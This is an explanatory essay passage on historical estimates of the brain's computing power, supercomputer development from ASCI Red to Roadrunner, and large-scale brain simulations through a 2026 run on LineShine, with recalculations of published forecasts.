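His answer was 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower. This is because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer might represent such a group with a single number.

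Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 pulses a second and got 10^16. Sandberg also got 10^16, but by counting links between cortical columns, clusters of about 100 neurons that he treated as single units. He assumed 10^8 columns, each connected to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links, and 100 pulses a second along each link. But his own figure of 30 billion cortical cells makes 3 × 10^8 columns. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, that raises his result ninefold, to 9 × 10^16.

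| Author | Connections | Signals per second on each | Operations per signal | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 (bits) | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Sandberg | 10^14 (between columns) | 100 | 1 | 10^16 |

Merkle's, Kurzweil's and Sandberg's estimates are within a factor of two of one another, but their inputs differ too much for this to count as confirmation. Merkle assumes ten times as many connections as Kurzweil and a twentieth of the firing rate.

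### Whether neurons average 100 pulses a second

Merkle's third calculation sets a limit on the firing rate, because each pulse uses energy. Many axons have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimeter apart, and the pulse jumps from gap to gap. At each jump the axon's membrane discharges and recharges like a capacitor. Merkle puts the capacitance of one gap and the insulated stretch beside it at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts:

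½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump

The brain consumes about 25 watts, of which Merkle allowed 10 for useful signaling. Ten watts pay for 2 × 10^15 jumps a second.

To convert jumps into synapse crossings, Merkle used the time it takes to recognize a picture, about 100 milliseconds. A synapse delays a signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It travels about 100 millimeters, from the eye to the back of the brain and somewhat beyond, so it crosses at most one synapse per millimeter, or one per jump. This gives a ceiling of about 2 × 10^15 crossings a second for the whole brain. From all three of his methods, he concluded that the brain's raw power lies between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

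Bostrom's inputs exceed this limit. They imply 5 × 10^16 crossings a second, and at Merkle's figure for the energy per crossing, that would take 250 watts, ten times what the brain consumes. Kurzweil's inputs would take 100 watts, and Merkle's own synapse count would take 50. With Bostrom's number of synapses, the average firing rate would have to fall to 10 pulses a second to stay within 25 watts, or to 4 pulses a second to stay within 10 watts.

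The weak point in Merkle's estimate is the conversion from jumps to synapses. Merkle counted the synapses that a signal crosses one after another on its way through the brain, but a single axon branches and reaches thousands of synapses at once. At one synapse per millimeter, a neuron with 5,000 synapses would need five meters of fiber. For 10^11 neurons, fiber only a thousandth of a millimeter thick would fill about 390 liters, while the brain's volume is about 1.5 liters. Synapses must therefore be much closer together, so a signal reaches more of them per millimeter, which raises the upper limit. However, Merkle notes that fibers without an insulating sheath use more energy, which lowers the limit. The energy budget suggests that an average of 100 pulses a second is too high but does not rule it out.

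Bostrom suspected that his inputs were too high, but he kept them partly because another simplification might have made his estimate too low. Whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of the signals it receives, so he thought a simulation might have to advance in steps of 1 millisecond rather than 10. An unoptimized program would then do ten times as much work. Such a program updates every synapse at every step, whether or not a signal arrives, so a low firing rate saves computing only if the software can skip idle synapses.

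### Instructions, bits and floating-point operations

None of these authors estimated the brain's computing power in FLOP/s. Merkle wrote that neither MIPS nor megaflops seemed quite appropriate, so he counted synapse crossings, jumps along axons and "analog adds". He considered an analog add more powerful than a synapse crossing, which would explain why his retina method gave a lower number than his synapse count.

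Moravec's instructions are the easiest of these units to convert. *Rise of the Robots* gives two examples of an instruction, adding two 10-digit numbers and storing the result in memory. Storing a number is not a floating-point operation, so a program that executes 10^14 instructions per second performs fewer than 10^14 FLOP/s. A 10-digit number also needs only about 34 bits, while TOP500 counts operations on 64-bit numbers. Sandberg complained that MIPS ratings depend heavily on the benchmark and the design of the chip, but Moravec answered that the benchmarks he used usually agree within a factor of two. That difference is small compared with the 18-doubling spread in the brain estimates.

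A larger error comes from assuming that a program can use a parallel machine's full speed. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the maker of the CM-5. There he tried to run a robot-mapping program on the CM-2, an earlier model, using 4,096 small processors in a grid. He tested half a dozen arrangements, but communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation could do 20. Nobody knew how much of a supercomputer's peak speed a program for a whole brain could use.

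Bostrom's estimate is harder to convert into operations per second because he multiplied signals per second by bits per signal, which gives a rate of information in bits per second. He treated each bit as one operation and did not explain why. If a computer does one operation per signal, his inputs give 5 × 10^16 operations per second. If it does two operations, multiplying each signal by the strength of the synapse and adding the product to a running total, as in a simple artificial neural network, they give 10^17, which happens to be his estimate.

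Simulating real synapses may take much more computation than that. Kurzweil's *SingularityisNear Appendix*, from a later book, uses 10^16 for reproducing what each region of the brain does. For a simulation that includes the important nonlinear behavior of every neuron and connection, he allows 1,000 calculations per signal and gets 10^19. That factor of 1,000 equals about ten doublings, or 10 to 15 years at the rates Bostrom used. A tenfold error in the firing rate moves the forecast date by only three to five years.

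Some readers asked what such an estimate would establish even if it were correct. *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (Merkle, 1989) quotes a correspondent, Thomas Donaldson, who thought he might find reasons to doubt the estimate by as much as a factor of ten, but called that "trivia" compared with the question of what the estimate signified.

### From brain estimates to dates

Bostrom's is the easiest forecast to check, because he stated his starting speed and his doubling times. He extrapolated with Moore's law, which he described as a doubling of processor speed every 18 months, although Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, had originally written in 1965 about how many components fit on a chip. Recent data suggested 12 months to Bostrom, so he used both. He started from a supercomputer of 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second in December 1997, which lies between ASCI Red's Linpack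 speed of 1.34 teraflops and its peak of 1.83. For Moravec's estimate the number of doublings is

log2(10^14 / (1.5 × 10^12)) = 6.1

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings from Dec. 1997 | Date at 12 months per doubling | Date at 18 months per doubling | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 6.1 | Jan. 2004 | Jan. 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 2.5 × 10^16 (Bostrom's inputs, 10 pulses a second) | 14.0 | Dec. 2011 | Dec. 2018 | none |
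| 10^17 (Bostrom, rounded) | 16.0 | Dec. 2013 | Dec. 2021 | none |
| 2.5 × 10^17 (Bostrom, unrounded) | 17.3 | Apr. 2015 | Dec. 2023 | 2015 or 2024 |

Only the unrounded product, 2.5 × 10^17, reproduces his later dates, so he probably extrapolated from it. His date of 2008 is about a year later than the calculation gives.

Bostrom thought Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, that is, after 2012. Progress might continue, but forecasts would then have to rest on physical feasibility, which shows what people could build but not when. The dates for Moravec's estimate fall within the fifteen years, but 2015 and 2024 do not. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that the hardware would likely exist before the end of the first quarter of the century. At 18 months per doubling, reaching his upper figure by then requires the trend to last about eleven years longer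 than he said one could rely on it.

Two years later, Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, kept the range of 10^14 to 10^17 and assumed a more cautious doubling time of two years. He still predicted that supercomputers would reach the upper figure before 2019, because he extrapolated from Blue Gene, a machine of more than 10^15 operations per second that IBM expected to finish around 2005. Going from 10^15 to 10^17 takes 6.6 doublings, or a little over 13 years. Starting from the fastest machine he listed for 2000, at 10^13, the same doubling time gives 2026 or 2027.

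Kurzweil's date depends on an unusually short doubling time. In 1992 he compared the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a specialized neural computer that could process 128 million connections a second. The brain was about 150 million times faster, a gap of 27 doublings. He argued that Moore's law doubles both the number of computing elements and the speed of each one every 18 months, so a neural computer's total power quadruples in that time, or doubles every nine months. At that rate, 27 doublings take about 20 years, so he forecast that a personal neural computer would match the brain's speed in 2012, though he expected memory to take until 2019. If he had assumed that total power doubles every 18 months, as Bostrom did in his slower case, the date would have been 2033. As evidence for his pace, Kurzweil cited a new Ricoh model that was 12 times faster than one from two years earlier. That growth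 is even faster than he assumed, but it comes from a single product line.

In 1998 Moravec put the largest supercomputers at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the brain. He expected their successors a decade later to be more than powerful enough, and home computers to follow before 2030. *Rise of the Robots* lists a $1,600 Apple laptop of 1999 at more than 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain. A laptop would reach that level in 2017 at 12 months per doubling, around the end of 2025 at 18 months, and in 2034 at 24 months. Moravec believed computing power was then doubling every 12 months, so his date for home computers left room for a slowdown.

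Moravec's dates for affordable brain-scale computers barely changed when he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. A decade later he expected ten times the speed at a tenth of the price by about 2030. He explained that computing costs had fallen faster in the 1990s, which made up for the harder target. The wiki page *Hans Moravec* repeats a claim that in 1988 he forecast human-level AI by 2010. Moravec's own account does not mention that date, and his forecast for 2020 or 2030 was only about hardware at a particular price.

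### When AI researchers would get the machines

AI researchers might have to wait for access to a supercomputer as powerful as the brain. Moravec thought it unlikely that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when physicists needed it for simulations and millions of people were available for less. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only once their computers cost about $1,000. Bostrom allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use fast enough hardware, depending on funding. The full ten years would move his earliest dates to between 2014 and 2018 and his latest to 2034.

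More money could shorten the delay, but not by much. Bostrom mentions that the US government had ordered a $94 million computer capable of 3 × 10^12 operations per second, only twice the speed of the fastest machine then running. Doubling a budget roughly doubles the speed, a gain the forecasters expected within 12 to 18 months without extra spending.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec why, if computing power sets the pace of AI, the field shouldn't fire most of its researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which a researcher and a 100 MIPS computer each cost $100,000 a year, and the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, each gets a machine of 10^8 MIPS in year 20. With only ten researchers and the same total budget, each could have a $10 million machine, which would reach that speed in year 14. Moravec doubted that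 ten people could do enough trial and error in that time to write the software.

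## 1999 to 2008: Blue Gene and the first petaflop machine

In 1999, the lowest of the main brain estimates was Moravec's 10^14 operations per second, about 40 times the Linpack speed of the fastest computer. On 6 December of that year, IBM announced that it would spend $100 million on a machine called Blue Gene, which it expected to finish within five years and to run at more than a petaflop (10^15 FLOP/s). The first Blue Gene reached about a third of a petaflop in 2005. Another IBM machine, Roadrunner, passed a petaflop on Linpack in June 2008.

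### Plans for a petaflop

Engineers were planning for a petaflop machine before anyone had built a teraflop one. US government agencies sponsored a workshop on the subject in Pasadena in February 1994, and more workshops followed during the decade. *Enabling Technologies for Petaflops Computing* (Sterling, Messina and Smith, 1995), the proceedings of the first workshop, forecast that such a machine would be feasible in about 20 years. The highest peak performance at the time was the Numerical Wind Tunnel's 236 gigaflops, so reaching a petaflop in 20 years would require 12 doublings, one every 20 months.

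IBM promised the same speed a decade sooner. *Blue Gene* (Clark, 1999) reproduces a Reuters report that the machine would be 500 times more powerful than any existing computer. A 500-fold gain is nine doublings, so IBM would have to double performance every 6.7 months to finish in five years. In an earlier post, Clark estimated that the same gain would take 15 years under Moore's law.

The plan relied on a very large number of very simple processors. Rible (1999), in *here 'they' go again*, passes on text from an internal IBM website that describes 32 processors on each chip, 64 chips on each board, 8 boards in each rack and 64 racks:

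32 × 64 × 8 × 64 = 1,048,576 processors

Blue Gene's processors, at one gigaflop each, had a combined peak of 1.05 petaflops. Peterson (1999) reports in *Simplicity makes for superfast computing* that each would have only 57 built-in instructions, compared with several hundred in ordinary processors. The smaller instruction set made the processors smaller, which left room for memory on the same chip. Each processor could also keep eight tasks open at once and switch to another when one had to wait for data.

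IBM's stated purpose was to simulate how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its folded shape determines what it does in the body. According to Computerworld New Zealand, simulating a single protein of 324 amino acids would take Blue Gene a year. A year at one petaflop is about 3.2 × 10^22 operations, slightly fewer than LineShine performed in its four-and-a-half-hour Linpack run in 2026. IBM also had commercial reasons. Crease (2003), in *IBM gears up to gene challenge*, writes that success would make computers of this size indispensable to the life sciences and other fields.

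### What IBM said about the brain

The 1999 announcement compared Blue Gene with the chess machine Deep Blue and with desktop computers, but not with the brain. Subscribers to the mailing list where Clark posted made that comparison the same day. One noted that 10^15 was only a hundred times less than the 10^17 that various people gave for the brain. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Blue Gene*, answered that Moravec's figure was just 10^14. He put the neocortex alone at 10^11 to 10^12, but he counted each firing of a neuron as one operation, however many synapses the signal reaches.

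IBM executives began making their own brain comparisons in June 2000, when the company presented ASCI White, a weapons-simulation computer for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California with a peak of 12.3 teraflops. In CBS News' *IBM Announces Latest Supercomputer*, senior vice president Nicholas Donofrio says it has "the computing capacity of about a mouse brain". According to the article, the human brain is about 1,000 times as fast as ASCI White, or 1.2 × 10^16 operations per second, and a supercomputer could exceed that in ten years at IBM's current rate of progress. IBM's previous machine for the laboratory had run at 3.87 teraflops 21 months earlier, so speed had doubled every 12.6 months. At that rate, a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings, would indeed take about ten and a half years.

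By November 2002, the target was much lower. Vox (2002), in *Interesting Supercomputer Article*, reproduces a *Baltimore Sun* report in which IBM officials say that two planned machines could approach the brain's raw processing power. IBM's Dave Turek said nobody expected one of them, ASCI Purple, "to pick up a brush and paint the Sistine Chapel any time soon". ASCI Purple was to run at 100 teraflops, which matches Moravec's estimate for the brain, cited by the *Sun*, but is less than a hundredth of the figure from 2000.

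### Bostrom's forecast from an unbuilt machine

In 2000, Bostrom used the planned Blue Gene to forecast that supercomputers would reach his upper brain estimate, 10^17, before 2019. He started from IBM's date of 2005 and added about 13 years of two-year doublings, which gives 2018. He called the two-year doubling time conservative, but it applied only from 2005 onward. Getting from the fastest machine of 2000 to Blue Gene in five years required a doubling every nine months. If he had assumed two-year doublings from 2000, his date would have been about eight years later, so the earlier date depended on IBM keeping its schedule.

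In an August 2000 postscript, Bostrom noted that Blue Gene would get its speed from parallelism, not from much faster processors. He therefore proposed treating Moore's law as a statement about how much computing power a fixed sum, such as $100 million, can buy. This is a better basis for long forecasts because speed records can also rise when a government spends more, and budgets cannot keep doubling.

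### Blue Gene/L

The first Blue Gene machine that IBM built differed from the one it had announced in 1999. In November 2001 the company formed a partnership with Livermore, which needed a computer for many kinds of physics. Adiga, Almasi and colleagues (2002), in *An Overview of The BlueGene/L Supercomputer*, call the new machine a first step toward a petaflop, with a more general design than the original plan. BlueGene/L used the PowerPC 440, a processor core that IBM normally put into embedded devices, and ran programs written with standard tools.

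Each Blue Gene/L chip held two of these processors. They ran at 700 million cycles per second and did four operations per cycle:

2 × 4 × 700 × 10^6 = 5.6 × 10^9 FLOP/s

The full machine had 65,536 such chips and a peak of 367 teraflops. The 1999 plan had called for half as many chips, each nearly six times as fast, at 32 gigaflops.

The clock was slow on purpose, since desktop processors of 2004 already exceeded 3 billion cycles per second. A circuit uses energy each time it charges and discharges, and the energy grows with the square of the voltage:

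power ∝ voltage² × clock rate

A slower circuit can also work at a lower voltage. In the ideal case, halving the clock rate halves the voltage too, and power falls to an eighth. Two slow processors can then do the work of a fast one using a quarter of the power. Real chips save less, because they need a minimum voltage and leak some current even when idle.

IBM also saved power by putting the processors, their fast memory and the network connections on one chip, which shortened the distance data had to travel and removed the need for a separate high-speed switch. Because the chips gave off little heat, engineers could fit 1,024 of them in a single air-cooled rack.

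A slow processor also wastes less time waiting for memory. Each Blue Gene chip could read 5.6 billion bytes per second from main memory, or 700 million 64-bit numbers, according to figures in *IBM Blue Gene Supercomputer* (Gara and Moreira, 2011). It had to perform only eight operations per number to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 120 on LineShine.

Blue Gene/L needed much less power for its speed than ASCI Purple, which IBM sold to the government under the same contract. Tech Monitor gives ASCI Purple's power as 4.7 megawatts for 100 teraflops, or 21 megaflops per watt. Adiga and colleagues aimed for 360 teraflops on about one megawatt, which would have been 17 times as many megaflops per watt. In tests, a Blue Gene/L with 16,000 processors in eight racks drew 216 kilowatts, or 27 kilowatts per rack. Chiu (2003), in *BlueGene/L Supercomputer*, had expected about 20 per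 rack. Sixty-four racks would draw 1.7 megawatts at the tested rate, and their performance per watt would still be ten times ASCI Purple's.

Having so many parts made breakdowns more likely. Adiga and colleagues wanted the full machine to run at least ten days between failures, but they predicted 0.89 uncorrectable hardware failures per week, or about one every eight days. They expected memory chips to cause 57% of these failures. ASCI Red had only a small fraction as many components, yet its designers had predicted an interruption every 27 hours.

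### Whether Blue Gene/L had matched Moravec's estimate

In October 2005 Bostrom added that Blue Gene/L had attained 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, exceeding Moravec's estimate. The next month's TOP500 list gave a higher Linpack speed of 280.6 teraflops, a figure that CRN's *IBM Teams With DOE To Build Supercomputer 30X Faster Than BlueGene* also reports.

 

Either speed is above 10^14, but Moravec had counted instructions, not floating-point operations, and a single instruction on Blue Gene/L could start four floating-point operations. The machine's 131,072 processors could issue at most 9.2 × 10^13 arithmetic instructions per second, just under his figure. They could also issue the same number of load and store instructions, for a total of 1.8 × 10^14 instructions per second.

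Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate for speed, but its 32 trillion bytes of memory were only about a third of the 100 trillion he estimated the brain stores. Bostrom had argued that memory would not limit brain simulations, because computers had always had about one byte for each operation per second. Blue Gene/L had less than a tenth of a byte for each operation per second.

### From the Earth Simulator to Roadrunner

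Blue Gene/L took the record from a machine of the older type. NEC built the Earth Simulator in Japan from 5,120 vector processors with a peak of 8 gigaflops each. In June 2002 it reached 35.86 teraflops on Linpack, five times ASCI White's best result, and it stayed in first place for more than two years. TOP500's figures for the period are:

| Machine | List | Processors or cores | Peak (teraflops) | Linpack (teraflops) | Linpack as share of peak |
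|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red (upgraded) | Nov. 1999 | 9,632 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 74% |
| ASCI White | June 2001 | 8,192 | 12.3 | 7.2 | 59% |
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 5,120 | 41.0 | 35.9 | 88% |
| Blue Gene/L | Nov. 2004 | 32,768 | 91.8 | 70.7 | 77% |
| Blue Gene/L | June 2005 | 65,536 | 183.5 | 136.8 | 75% |
| Blue Gene/L | Nov. 2005 | 131,072 | 367.0 | 280.6 | 76% |
| Blue Gene/L | Nov. 2007 | 212,992 | 596.4 | 478.2 | 80% |
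| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 122,400 | 1,375.8 | 1,026 | 75% |

In September 2004, the 16,000-processor Blue Gene/L reached 36.01 teraflops, beating the Earth Simulator by less than half a percent. *IBM Claims Its BlueGene Supercomputer Is the Fastest* (2004) puts its size at a hundredth of the Earth Simulator's, and Datamation says it used a twentieth of the power. Over the next 14 months, IBM increased its speed almost eightfold by adding racks, without changing the chip.

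The Blue Gene line reached its original target late. IBM announced a successor, Blue Gene/P, in June 2007, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility said it could run continuously above a petaflop. Each chip had a peak of 13.6 gigaflops, so a petaflop took 72 racks. Argonne National Laboratory ordered 32 racks, or 445 teraflops, according to its *Powerful Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Argonne to address most-challenging science problems* (2007). A 72-rack machine at Jülich in Germany had a peak just above a petaflop in 2009, more than four years after IBM's deadline.

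By 2008, Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, had run at a measured 1.026 petaflops. In *Petaflop!*, Modha (2008), an IBM researcher whose group ran brain models on Blue Gene machines, quotes a press report that Roadrunner was twice as fast as the previous record holder.

Roadrunner combined two kinds of chip. Ordinary AMD processors ran the operating system and sent most of the arithmetic to 12,240 PowerXCell chips, a version of the processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. Each PowerXCell had eight small cores for arithmetic and one general-purpose core, with a combined peak of 108.8 gigaflops. These chips supplied 97% of the machine's peak performance. The design required programmers to divide their code among three kinds of core and write instructions for moving data between separate memories.

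The first measured petaflop came three and a half years after IBM's deadline but about six years before the Pasadena workshop's date. It also came earlier than the long-term trend implied. Chiu's chart of peak speeds since the 1940s shows a doubling every 18 months. At that pace, starting from ASCI Red in June 1997, peak speed would have reached a petaflop in 2011.

Bostrom's date shifts if Roadrunner replaces the planned Blue Gene as the starting point. At two years per doubling, a machine would reach 10^17 in the second half of 2021 instead of 2018. At the pace of the preceding 11 years, it would do so in 2015.

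### Where the growth came from

Linpack speed rose 961-fold between ASCI Red in June 1997 and Roadrunner in June 2008. That is 9.9 doublings in 132 months, or one every 13.3 months. Peak speed grew at almost the same rate, since both machines reached about three-quarters of their peak on Linpack.

| From | To | Growth in peak | From more processors or cores | From faster ones | Doubling time (months) |
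|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, June 1997 | Earth Simulator, June 2002 | 28× | 0.7× | 40× | 12.5 |
| Earth Simulator, June 2002 | Blue Gene/L, Nov. 2005 | 9.0× | 25.6× | 0.35× | 13.0 |
| Blue Gene/L, Nov. 2005 | Roadrunner, June 2008 | 3.7× | 0.9× | 4.0× | 16.3 |
| ASCI Red, June 1997 | Roadrunner, June 2008 | 947× | 16.9× | 56× | 13.4 |

Over the whole period, faster cores account for 5.8 doublings in peak speed and additional cores for 4.1. Counting chips instead of cores gives a different split, because ASCI Red had one core per chip and a PowerXCell had nine. Roadrunner had 18,360 chips, 2.5 times as many as ASCI Red had in June 1997. That increase accounts for 1.3 doublings, and faster chips account for the other 8.5.

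Higher spending contributed one to one and a half doublings. The agreement for the complete ASCI Red was worth $46 million, and the press reported that Roadrunner cost $100 million to $133 million. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Most of the extra money was spent on more chips, so this gain overlaps with the gain from the increased number of chips. Peak speed per dollar, the measure Bostrom had recommended, doubled about every 16 months.

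Higher clock rates contributed a large part of the gain per chip. A PowerXCell ran at 3.2 billion cycles per second, 16 times the 200 million of ASCI Red's Pentium Pro. Clock rates had almost stopped rising by 2008, so the next thousandfold increase had to come from other sources.

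## 2005 to 2026: brain simulations on supercomputers

In May 2005, IBM and EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, started the Blue Brain Project. They planned to simulate brain tissue with 10,000 neurons on a Blue Gene machine. In September 2026, a team at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported a simulation on the LineShine supercomputer with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The simulated neurons are far simpler than those planned for Blue Brain, and their synapses cannot change through learning.

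### What the program computes at each step

The largest simulations use point neurons, which ignore a cell's shape and reduce it to a few numbers. A common type is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its main variable is V, the voltage across the cell's membrane. The program advances in steps of a millisecond or less, and at each step it updates every neuron:

V_new = V + (Δt / τ) × (V_rest − V + R × I)

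Incoming current I raises the voltage V, and a leak pulls it back toward its resting value, V_rest. Δt is the length of the time step, τ sets the speed of the leak, and R is the membrane's resistance. If V passes a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse, called a spike, and the program resets V.

The program then sends the spike to every processor that holds a receiving neuron. There it looks up the spike's synapses and reads the target, strength and delay of each one. It adds the strength to the target's input at the time the spike is due to arrive. If the model includes learning, the program also adjusts the strength, usually according to the timing of spikes in the sending and receiving neurons.

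More detailed models divide a neuron into compartments, each with its own voltage. They also compute the currents through ion channels, which are pores that let charged particles cross the membrane.

A simulation's real-time factor is the number of seconds it takes to compute one second of brain activity. A factor of 1 means the simulation runs as fast as a brain, and a higher factor means it runs slower.

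### Why memory and communication run out first

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes Digital Brain, a simulator from Fudan University in Shanghai that uses point neurons, which need little arithmetic. It simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs (graphics processors, each with thousands of small arithmetic units). With neurons firing about 7 times a second, one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate.

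Suppose that updating a neuron takes 10 operations and passing a spike across a synapse takes 2. With steps of one millisecond, a simulated second requires

86 × 10^9 × 1,000 × 10 + 47.8 × 10^12 × 7 × 2 ≈ 1.5 × 10^15 operations

That works out to 1.7 billion operations per second on each of the 14,012 GPUs over 65 seconds. The chips ran at 1.1 billion cycles per second, so each one did about one and a half useful operations per cycle. The real program does more work per update, because it has four types of synapse and adds random noise. Even with ten times as many operations, most of the arithmetic units would have been idle.

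Reading the synapses from memory takes much of the time. *CerebroSim*, the paper on the LineShine simulation, explains that the program can store each sending neuron's synapses together, but the neurons they reach are scattered across memory. The program does only one or two arithmetic operations per read, while LineShine's processors need about 120 operations per number read to stay busy.

Messages between processors are also inefficient, because they are small and go to many places. On LineShine, the average spike message held 357 bytes, and each process sent messages to an average of about 19,000 others. The network needs packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed. A spike in the simulated brain takes an average of 76 time steps to reach its target, so the team's program can bundle messages that are going the same way into larger packets and send them while it computes. The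 whole simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast this way as it did with standard communication routines.

The synapses also have to fit in memory. The LineShine team drew each synapse's target, strength and delay from a random-number generator. Instead of storing these values, the program can regenerate them from the same starting value each time a neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method requires more arithmetic, but memory is the scarcer resource. It works only if synapses never change, because the generator cannot reproduce strengths that have been altered by learning.

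The full LineShine run used 18,432 nodes and sustained 24.44 petaflops, 1.1% of those nodes' peak. In *The need for modern computing paradigm*, Végh and Tisan (2019) had argued that synchronizing processors would limit brain simulations to an even smaller share of peak than the sparse-equation benchmark HPCG, though they said their exact limit was a guess. LineShine reaches 0.8% of its peak on HPCG, so they had the order wrong in this case, but both shares are very low.

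### Blue Brain and Bostrom's extrapolation

The Blue Brain team wanted to model a neocortical column, a small cylinder of cortex, within two to three years. The model's neurons would have realistic branches and ion channels, and 10 million to 100 million synapses would connect them. The team planned to run the simulation in real time on a 22.8-teraflops Blue Gene/L.

In his October 2005 postscript, Bostrom extrapolated from this plan to the whole brain and got about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. He did not show the calculation. The simplest version starts with the speed per neuron:

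22.8 × 10^12 / 10,000 = 2.28 × 10^9 FLOP/s

Bostrom's original paper gives the brain 10^11 neurons, which makes the total 2.3 × 10^20, more than ten times his figure. Scaling by synapses instead gives other answers:

| Scaled by | Number in the column | Number in the brain | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^4 | 10^11 (Bostrom's count) | 2.3 × 10^20 |
| Neurons | 10^4 | 10^10 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
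| Synapses | 10^8 | 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^8 | 5 × 10^14 (Bostrom's count) | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| Synapses | 10^7 | 5 × 10^14 (Bostrom's count) | 1.1 × 10^21 |

To get 2 × 10^19, he must have assumed about 10^10 neurons or 10^14 synapses, or made a mistake. The counts in his own paper give a result 5 to 50 times higher.

At least one later forecast repeated the error. A questionnaire on diyhpl.us cites the figure and infers that simulating a brain may take machines 10,000 times faster than the best of 2008, which might exist around 2035. That date implies a doubling every two years. At the same pace from Roadrunner's petaflop, using 2.3 × 10^20 instead gives a date of late 2043.

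Bostrom also wrote that if Blue Brain succeeded, it would provide "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power needed for human intelligence. A working model of a column would not provide that evidence, because a model can match recordings from a piece of tissue and still omit something that a whole brain needs to think.

The questionnaire's editor notes that the project did model its column. In 2015, project leader Henry Markram and his colleagues published the detailed account, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. Their model of rat cortex had about 31,000 neurons, three times the planned number, and 37 million synapses. The human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

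### IBM's cat-scale run and Markram's objection

In November 2009, Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM reported a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. It ran on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P at Lawrence Livermore with 147,456 processors, and filled the machine's 144 terabytes of memory, or about 16 bytes per synapse. When neurons fired once a second on average, the simulation ran 643 times slower than real time, and it slowed in proportion as they fired more often.

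Markram, whose own project had started as a partnership with IBM, wrote to the company's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax. He objected that the model used point neurons with no branches and no detailed ion channels, and said it did not come close to the complexity of an ant's brain.

Markram was defending a rival approach, but his description of the model was accurate. IBM had matched the number of neurons and synapses in a cat's cortex but had not shown that the model did anything a cat does. Markram's letter did not settle whether a neuron's branches and ion channels matter for intelligence. Modha's model included synapses that learn, which the much larger LineShine model of 2026 lacks.

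In 2012 the same IBM group used a program called Compass to simulate a brain-inspired chip it was designing. The largest simulation had 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses. It used all 96 racks of Sequoia, a Blue Gene/Q at Livermore, and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The chip's design allowed only 256 synapses per neuron, so reaching the brain's 100 trillion synapses took about six times as many neurons as a human brain has. IBM said this was not a biologically realistic simulation of the brain.

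Based on Sequoia's peak of 20.1 petaflops, running Compass in real time would have required a machine with a peak of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, assuming the program used the larger machine as efficiently as it used Sequoia.

### Scaling up the K computer run

In August 2013, Japanese and German researchers announced that they had simulated a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer, which they described as 1% of the brain's network. Simulating one second took 40 minutes, or 2,400 times as long as real time. The run used 82,944 processors with a peak of 128 gigaflops each, or 10.6 petaflops in total.

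A machine for the whole brain would have to handle a network 100 times as large, and to keep up with real time it would have to work 2,400 times as fast:

10.6 × 10^15 × 100 × 2,400 = 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The answer depends on whether the 1% is measured in neurons or synapses. The run had 2% of the brain's 86 billion neurons, which gives 1.3 × 10^21. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, as the LineShine team assumed, the run had about 10% of them, which gives 2.4 × 10^20.

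The highest of these figures is 25 million times Moravec's estimate of 10^14, 25,000 times Bostrom's 10^17, and 250 times the 10^19 that Kurzweil allowed for a detailed simulation. It is also more than 900 times LineShine's peak.

But this calculation measures how much hardware the program occupied rather than how much arithmetic it needed. Suppose again that updating a neuron takes 10 operations and sending a spike across a synapse takes 2, with steps of 0.1 milliseconds and 8 spikes per neuron per second. Simulating one second of activity in the K computer's network then takes about 3.4 × 10^14 operations. In the 40 minutes the simulation took, the processors could have performed 2.5 × 10^19, or 75,000 times as many.

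Multiplying the smaller number by 100 gives 3.4 × 10^16 operations per second for the whole brain. This is close to the estimates that Merkle, Kurzweil and Bostrom got by counting signals, as expected, because it uses the same method. Their estimates are reasonable for the arithmetic in a network of point neurons, but a supercomputer running such a network in 2013 needed a peak speed tens of thousands of times higher than the arithmetic alone required.

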